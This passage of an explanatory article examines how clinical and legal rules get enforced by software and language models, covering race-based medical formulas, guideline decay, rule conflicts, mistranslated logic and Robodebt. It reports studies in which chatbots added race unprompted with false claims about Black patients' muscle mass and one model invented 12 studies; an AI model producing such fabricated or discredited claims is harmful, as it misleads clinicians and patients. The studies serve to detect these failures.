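*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* reviews evidence that smaller lung volumes are not harmless in Black patients, which weakens the case for the lower standard. Low lung function is associated with higher mortality in every racial group, and race-adjusted equations don't predict clinical events better than race-neutral ones. They may also make doctors underestimate how severe lung disease is in Black patients. Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *Race-Specific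 Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea*, likewise found that race-specific equations did not improve models of breathlessness or of lung changes visible on CT scans. In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations.

More Black patients now count as impaired, which can help or harm them. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* notes that this classification affects disability benefits and the timing of treatment, but also chemotherapy doses, insurance premiums and eligibility for jobs such as firefighting. Someone who now qualifies for disability payments might have lost a job earlier if the same result had been applied then.

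### Withdrawn formulas in language models

A language model can repeat a formula like these even when no one enforces it, because textbooks and websites published it for years. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each. All four models gave some answers containing discredited claims about race.

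When the researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how to calculate eGFR, both models sometimes included race even though the question did not mention it. In some answers, they justified this with false statements about Black people's muscle mass, so a biased rule also led to a hallucination. For lung capacity, the models brought up race only when the researchers mentioned it. The bad answers often appeared in only some of the five attempts, so asking each question once could have missed them.

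*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* later tested two of Google's medical models on the same nine questions. The newer one, Med-PaLM 2, answered the questions about lung capacity, brain size and the genetics of race without inappropriate racial content and corrected their false premises. Other answers still showed some of the behaviours that Omiye and colleagues had reported. All of these models are several generations old, so the results are mainly evidence of how a withdrawn rule persists in training data. Current models may well have learned about the 2021 change, but a hospital could bring the multiplier back by including an old protocol in the prompt.

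### Removing race and sex from the input

Software can apply a ban on using race or sex as a hard constraint by deleting those fields before the model receives the case, but other information may still reveal them. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a forbidden one. For example, a first name suggests a person's sex, an address can suggest race, and a list of medicines may suggest either.

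In the triage study by Young and Matthews, Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in 11.7% of pairs, but in 0.5% of pairs when software removed the patient's name, age and gender. This was close to the 0.4% rate at which it changed its answer when the input stayed the same. The removal lowered its agreement with the hospital's triage levels by only 2.3%.

The result is less impressive than it looks. The two versions of each case differed in gender and name, and the software deleted both, so the remaining texts should have been practically the same. A model nearly always gives the same answer to identical text. The test can't show whether real women and men with the same illness would be treated alike, because their notes may describe it differently.

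The study also tested which details the models were responding to. Changing the gender alone did not bias Gemini against women, but changing the gender and name together did. With DeepSeek, changing the gender alone was enough. A filter that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

Deleting a patient's demographic details can also remove information a doctor needs. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* considers it reasonable to hide race and sex in triage, where neither should affect priority, but points out that sex is relevant to diagnosis because some symptoms differ between women and men.

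A ban on using group membership in decisions conflicts with some fairness constraints too. A lender can't apply the separate loan thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed without using each applicant's group. If the ban also covers storing this information, nobody can compare error rates between groups. Developers can avoid this problem by hiding race from the model but keeping it in a separate file for testing.

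### When leaving out race makes errors less equal

A feature can mean different things in different groups. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in each of two groups have a parent or sibling who had bowel cancer. Doctors record all 20 in group A but only 10 in group B. Everyone in A with an empty family history field has no such relative, but in B, 10 of the 90 people with an empty field do. A model that doesn't know the group has to treat an empty field the same way in both.

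Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found a similar pattern among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of bowel cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history, although they developed the disease more often. A reported history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% among white participants but made no difference among Black participants.

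The researchers then built two models to predict the risk. The one without race gave family history the same weight for everyone, underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. The other included race and allowed the weight of family history to differ by race. Black participants made up 66.1% of the highest-risk half selected by the model without race, and 74.4% of the half selected by the model with it. If doctors used the models to decide whom to screen, leaving out race would deny screening to some Black patients who needed it.

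Poor records may not account for the whole difference. Among people with no reported family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer than white participants, and access to care or the environment could explain some of that gap. Neither model ranked individuals well. For Black participants, the AUC was 0.608 without race and 0.611 with it, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Adding race mostly corrected the average predicted risk for each group.

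Khor and colleagues studied the return of bowel cancer after surgery in 4,230 patients in California. They compared two models, one that left out race and one that included it and let the effect of race vary with cancer stage. Each model flagged a patient if the predicted risk of recurrence within three years was at least 5%. Net benefit, expressed as a percentage of the best possible score, weighs the recurrences a model catches against its false alarms.

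| Group | Recurrences missed: without → with race | False alarms among patients without recurrence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |

The model without race missed recurrences about three to four times as often in Hispanic and Asian patients as in white patients. Including race reduced the misses in all three minority groups but increased them in white patients, so the overall share of recurrences missed hardly changed. It also made false alarms much less equal across groups. Including race did improve fairness on several measures, as the researchers conclude, but it lowered the net benefit for both Black and white patients. For Hispanic patients,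 closely following everyone would have scored 67.5%, better than any model they tried.

The Asian group had only about 60 recurrences, so the drop from 10.0% to 1.6% means roughly one missed patient instead of six. Two further models used race more heavily, letting the effect of every risk factor vary by race, and they ranked patients less accurately in every group than the model without race.

### The case for leaving race out

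Opponents of race adjustment also have objections unrelated to accuracy. Khor and colleagues set out the main ones, although their own results favour including race. A race-adjusted model judges a person partly by the average of a group. It may also encourage doctors to regard race as a biological cause, when it often stands in for poverty, pollution or poor access to care. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* reports the further argument that race is an unreliable proxy for genetic differences, and that the race people declare may not match their ancestry.

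The kidney multiplier and the bowel cancer model use race in much the same way but have opposite effects on Black patients. The multiplier made them look healthier and delayed their care, while the cancer model identified more of them for screening. A rule that banned or allowed every use of race would treat the two alike. Zink and colleagues warn that race adjustment can also fail when the outcome in the training data is biased, because the model then learns that bias more precisely.

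Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, recommend considering social and environmental causes directly instead of using race as a stand-in for biology. This would meet most of the objections if the data existed. In the bowel cancer study, however, family history still predicted cancer better in white participants after the researchers added education, income and insurance to the model. Those variables couldn't make up for family histories that nobody had recorded. Better interviews could fill in the missing histories, which might make it less necessary to include race in a model.

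## Outdated, conflicting and mistranslated rules

A program that enforced the kidney formula with the race multiplier would have repeated the same error for 12 years, until researchers published a replacement. Rules can also contradict one another, or change meaning when someone translates them into code.

### How quickly guidelines age

*Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites research in which about 20% of clinical recommendations were out of date within three years. A recommendation counts as out of date once relevant new evidence appears, so following it may not yet harm anyone. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* found that 25 of 113 recommendations sampled from four Spanish guidelines, which were about four to five years old, potentially needed an update.

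Recommendations changed faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers wrote "living" guidelines that they revised as evidence arrived. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* followed 1,182 recommendations from 26 of these guidelines. The median lifespan was 739 days overall and 354 days for recommendations about treatments and other interventions.

Ordinary guidelines can go much longer between revisions. *Updated recommendations* reports a median gap of 7.2 years between versions for nine guidelines that NICE revised between 2007 and 2013. If 20% of recommendations go out of date every three years, about 40% would be out of date after 7.2 years. *Finding a needle in a haystack* describes a search for guidelines on the psychological care of people with cancer. The most common reason for excluding a guideline was that nobody had updated it in ten years.

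Some recommendations rest on weak evidence. *Analysis of the Status of Chinese clinical practice guidelines development* found that only 27 of 143 Chinese guidelines from 1997 to 2007 were evidence-based. That figure is too old to describe Chinese guidelines today, but weak evidence is still a problem for software, because a rule program treats a committee's opinion and the result of a large trial alike unless the developer records how strong the evidence is. Developers could enforce only the well-supported recommendations as hard constraints and put the others in the prompt.

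Whether enforcement helps depends on the share of patients for whom the rule is wrong, not the share of recommendations that are outdated. One outdated threshold for a common disease can affect more patients than fifty outdated recommendations for rare ones.

### Predicting an update and checking the text

Cancer specialists in German-speaking countries publish their guidelines on the website Onkopedia. In February 2024 they began revising the one on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of rare blood cancers, and published the new version in October 2025. In August 2025, while the drafts were still confidential, Knauer, Greß and colleagues gave the 2021 version to two models with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and asked them to predict the changes (*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, 2026).

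The published revision contained 30 substantive changes. OpenAI's model predicted 11 of them fully and two partly, for a score of 40%. Gemini predicted ten fully and two partly, for 36.7%. A third doctor, who didn't know which model had made each prediction, scored the two models at 38.3% and 35%. The models did best on changes to how doctors classify the disease, and they missed all four changes to radiotherapy.

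Many of the mistakes were errors of judgment. Both models tended to overstate new evidence. For example, they predicted that a newer drug combination would replace the standard one, but the committee kept both as options. They also presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard care in Germany. OpenAI's model invented 12 studies. If a developer had turned these drafts into hard rules, the software could have forbidden treatments that the committee still allowed.

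The score measures agreement with a committee, which may itself have overlooked some evidence. Both models are more than a year old, so newer ones might do better.

The same two models did much better on narrower tasks. Both used web search to look up specific facts about 80 named trials. OpenAI's model was right 99.2% of the time and Gemini 94.8%. In December 2025, Knauer and colleagues had the models audit 28 recently updated guidelines. Gemini listed suspected errors, OpenAI's model checked the list, and doctors reviewed what remained. The team found a median of 16.5 language and formatting errors per guideline, and content errors in most guidelines.

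One of these errors was in the formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in a type of leukaemia. The published version could classify a high-risk patient as low-risk and so change the first treatment. Software that followed it exactly would have reproduced the error, as with the kidney formula.

Auditing each guideline cost less than $0.50 and took 10 to 15 minutes of a doctor's time. Nobody independently checked the guidelines for errors the models had missed, so an audit that finds no errors doesn't show that a guideline is correct.

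### One patient and two guidelines

Ana, a hypothetical patient, has type 2 diabetes, moderate kidney disease and blood pressure so low that it makes her dizzy. One rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a diabetes drug that also protects the kidneys, for patients with diabetes and an eGFR between 30 and 45. Another prohibits the drug for patients with symptoms of low blood pressure. Each rule makes sense for the condition it addresses, but no prescription can satisfy both.

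Both rules come from *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026), which translated 12 Chinese guidelines on these drugs into logic. A solver then checked pairs of rules with differing advice to see whether any patient could meet the conditions of both.

| How the two groups of patients relate | Conflicting pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
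| Same group | 37 | Continue or stop the SGLT2 inhibitor in patients on dialysis |
| One group inside the other | 115 | "Avoid" metformin below an eGFR of 45, "contraindicated" below 30 |
| Groups overlap | 2,442 | Ana |

Overlapping groups account for 94% of the pairs, though the paper's abstract gives 90.6%. Xie and Du conclude that guidelines for single diseases are inadequate for patients with several. The count probably exaggerates the problem, because one warning about low blood pressure counts as a conflict with every rule that recommends the drug. A doctor would usually read such a warning as an exception. The metformin example is mild too, since both rules advise against the drug. The first row has only 37 pairs, but they are harder to dismiss.

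They also tested whether language models could find conflicts without a solver. On a set of 226 pairs, GPT-5 found only 19% of the conflicts and had an F1 score of 0.298, compared with 0.861 for the system with the solver. The comparison favours the solver, because the researchers built the test from that system's output and then had experts correct it. A conflict that the system had overlooked was unlikely to appear in the test. Only 20 of the test's 97 conflicts were of Ana's kind, so it also provides little evidence about the most common type.

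### What a solver does with a contradiction

The result depends on the kind of solver. If every answer must satisfy all the rules, Ana's case has no permitted answer. A hard output layer divides by the total probability of the permitted outputs, which is zero here, so it can't return anything. In tests by Bortolotti and colleagues, language models wrote rules for such layers, and three of the formulas they wrote from detailed descriptions contradicted themselves, so no output could satisfy them.

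A system that returns nothing at least shows that something is wrong, but a checker that looks for counterexamples, like the chest X-ray system described earlier, can fail without warning. If the rules contradict each other for some patient, no situation satisfies all of them. The solver then finds no counterexample to any diagnosis, so the checker accepts every diagnosis.

Prolog fails in another way. Ana's two rules look like this:

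```
advice(P, prescribe) :- diabetes(P), egfr(P, E), E >= 30, E =< 45.
advice(P, withhold)  :- symptomatic_hypotension(P).
```

Prolog tries the clauses in order, so its first answer to `advice(ana, X)` is "prescribe". If the programmer swaps the two clauses, the first answer is "withhold". A user can ask for further answers, but software that takes only the first one hides the conflict and makes Ana's treatment depend on which guideline the programmer entered first.

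### A tax section with two readings

A single law can also contain a conflict. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people sell their home without paying tax on the profit, up to $250,000 for one person or $500,000 for a couple who both meet the conditions. The main condition is having lived in the home for two years. People who have to sell sooner, for example because of a new job, get a limit reduced in proportion to the time they lived there. The section applies this reduction to the individual or the joint limit, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't specify which applies when only one spouse has completed the two years.

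The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky identified the problem, and Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, turned it into a Prolog program. In their main case, a husband has lived in his house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and a year later they sell because her place of work has changed. The two readings give different limits:

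- Separate limits for each spouse: $250,000 + $250,000 × 12/24 = $375,000
- One reduced limit for the couple: $500,000 × 12/24 = $250,000

The paper describes the amounts as $500,000 and $375,000, but its results match the calculation above. On a profit of $400,000, the couple would owe tax on either $25,000 or $150,000, depending on the reading. In general, if one spouse qualifies fully and the other has completed m of the 24 months, the readings differ by $250,000 × (1 − m/24). The program's results followed this pattern when it varied the time since one spouse had last used the exclusion, with the gap falling from almost $240,000 at one month to zero at 24.

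The first version of the program, which GPT-4o helped to write, contained only the separate limits. It would have returned $375,000 every time without indicating that the law allowed another result. Yadamsuren and colleagues added the second reading after GPT-5 compared their code with Lawsky's earlier programs. The solver could then find every combination of dates for which the readings differ, but only because a person had already noticed both. On its own, GPT-4o found the ambiguity with one of three prompts, which quoted "whichever is applicable".

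### Priorities and exceptions

The usual remedy for a conflict is to decide in advance which rule prevails. In Ana's case, a programmer could add an exception to the first clause:

```
advice(P, prescribe) :- diabetes(P), egfr(P, E), E >= 30, E =< 45,
                        \+ symptomatic_hypotension(P).
```

The sign "\\+" means "cannot be proved", so the program no longer prescribes the drug if the record shows symptoms of low blood pressure. But it still prescribes the drug if nobody recorded whether the patient had such symptoms. A safer version would require an explicit "no" and refer the case to a doctor when the information is missing.

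Writing every exception by hand becomes impractical with thousands of conflicting pairs, so developers can use general priorities instead. A specific rule can override a general one, or a newer rule an older one. Specificity doesn't help Ana, because neither rule's group of patients contains the other's. Ranking warnings above recommendations would settle her case and probably many others like it, but would also withhold the drug from some patients whose benefit outweighs the risk. For patients on dialysis, the two rules cover exactly the same people, so the newer rule might take priority. Otherwise, a committee has to choose between them.

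Catala, the programming language for legislation, is built around general rules and exceptions. Yadamsuren and colleagues write that the programmer must put potentially conflicting rules in order before the program runs. For Section 121, this means choosing between $375,000 and $250,000. Catala can require the programmer to choose, but the choice is a legal judgment. Regulations from the US tax authority have since settled on the separate limits.

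### Formulas that forbid too much or too little

A correct rule can be mistranslated into code. Bortolotti and colleagues measured this by having 11 open language models, instead of experts, write the rules for the 18 tasks in auto-nesy-bench, described earlier. For each task, a model received the labels, their meanings and a description of the rule in ordinary language. It then wrote a logical formula in one of five formats, and could correct its syntax if software rejected the result.

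The researchers graded each formula by comparing the label combinations it permits with those the correct rule permits. For example, if the correct rule is that exactly one of A, B and C is true, it permits three combinations.

- A **strict** formula permits only valid combinations but leaves some out. "Exactly one, and not C" permits two of the three.
- A **permissive** formula permits every valid combination and some invalid ones. "At most one" also permits the case where none is true.
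- An **incomparable** formula makes both kinds of mistake.

Xie and Du's system mistranslated about a fifth of the 565 guideline rules that an expert checked. In more than half of these errors, it dropped context, such as a heading limiting a recommendation to people with type 2 diabetes. A checker that enforced the shortened rule on everyone could reject correct answers for people without diabetes.

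The best model in the benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average F1 score of 0.786 across all formats and 0.954 with the best format, which had the model write Python code. Smaller models often wrote formulas that software couldn't read. The description of the rule mattered as much as the model. With the best format, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 16 of 18 formulas exactly right when the description spelled out each part of the rule, but only nine when it was a brief account in ordinary prose. Guidelines and statutes often leave context to the reader, so the lower result may better indicate how models would do with them.

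The researchers then took formulas from three of the models, built each into a hard output layer, and trained a network with it. The table compares the results with those of the same network trained with the experts' formula.

| Task | Formula | Combinations permitted, relative to the correct rule | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns of shapes | Correct | 1 | −0.04 to −0.05 |
| Patterns of shapes | Strict | 0.02 | −0.11 |
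| Patterns of shapes, brief description | Strict | 0.02 | −0.26 to −0.36 |
| Chest X-rays | Correct | 1 | −0.06 |
| Chest X-rays, brief description | Strict | 0.94 | −0.27 |
| Shortest path on a map | Permissive | 1.75 | −0.01 to −0.03 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | Correct | 1 | −0.06 to −0.07 |
| Photographs, 10 classes, brief description | Permissive | 19 | −0.06 to −0.07 |

Strict formulas lowered F1 far more than permissive ones did. The permissive formula for photographs allowed 19 times too many combinations, yet it lowered F1 no more than a correct formula did. Even correct formulas lowered F1 on several tasks, and on sudoku those written from the brief description lowered it by 0.23 to 0.49. Some of each loss therefore has nothing to do with translation. For the strict formula that lowered F1 by 0.11, mistranslation may account for only 0.06 or 0.07 of the loss.

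The number of combinations a formula leaves out can be a misleading measure of how serious its error is. Four chest X-ray findings can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and the strict formula left out only one, but F1 still fell by half. The missing combination was probably a common one, such as an X-ray with no findings. A hospital that tested the formula on a few unusual cases might have missed the error.

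Monitoring violations wouldn't have revealed it either. All of these networks had a violation rate of zero, because every output that a strict formula permits also satisfies the correct rule. Soft constraints, which penalize violations during training, did less harm. F1 fell by 0.21 with the strict chest X-ray formula, and the 0.11 loss on patterns of shapes shrank to 0.05.

Permissive formulas do little harm in these tests because the network also learns from labelled examples. If no example pairs M1 with Stage II, the network rarely outputs that pair even when the formula allows it. Bortolotti and colleagues limit this conclusion to test data that resemble the training data. At a hospital with different scanners or sicker patients, the patterns the network learned may no longer be reliable, and a permissive formula won't stop the resulting errors. Developers often want a hard rule for such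 unfamiliar cases, so the benchmark doesn't show that permissive formulas are safe.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a mistranslated rule to many people, although it involved no learned model. From 2015 to 2019, software compared the income welfare recipients had reported with tax office records. The law based benefits on a person's income in each two-week period, but the tax records generally covered a whole year. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every period. People who couldn't disprove that figure, for example with old payslips, were told they owed money.

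Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 periods of a year, then loses the job and receives A$600 in benefits in each of the other 13. In this simplified example, benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$300 per period. The person had no income while on benefits, so owes nothing. But the software averages the A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives an income of A$1,000 in every period. At that income, each benefit payment would have been A$350 lower, so the software bills the person for 13 × A$350 = A$4,550.

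The software did this arithmetic correctly and applied the same formula to everyone. The formula was roughly right for people with a steady income but wrong for those with irregular work, and many people who need benefits for part of a year work irregularly. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. A single caseworker who misunderstood the law would have harmed far fewer people, and colleagues might have decided similar cases correctly.

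### Overrides, versions and audits

An override lets a doctor or official accept an answer that the rule rejects. This helps the person concerned, but the rule stays wrong for everyone else unless somebody reports the problem and has the authority to fix it. From 2017, members of an Australian review tribunal set aside individual Robodebt debts because income averaging didn't prove that the person owed anything, but the scheme continued for more than two years. There is little direct evidence on how well overrides work with language models. At a minimum, the reviewer has to see the rejected answer. In the test of the medical-advice checker described earlier, the physician saw only a standard message in its place.

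Versioning means storing each rule with its source and the dates on which it applies. Developers should keep old rules, because a program that reviews a 2017 tax return needs the limits for 2017. Before using a new version, they can run it on a fixed set of past cases and examine every result that changes. In the study of tax forms described earlier, test returns showed that one of GPT-6's revisions, which could otherwise have looked like an improvement, had made its program worse.

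Audits of the rules, like the one at Onkopedia, can begin before the rules are in use. Once they are in use, someone also has to review a random sample of rejected cases. If the system prompts the model to retry after a rejection, developers need to keep the first rejected draft, because the final answer will always fit the rule.

Suppose a hospital's software rejects 200 records in a month. A doctor compares 50 of them with the patients' notes and finds that ten were correct. This suggests that about 20% of the rejections were wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 33%. The ten cases may be more useful than the rate. If eight of them broke the same rule, that rule is probably outdated or mistranslated, and the hospital can suspend it while someone checks the source.
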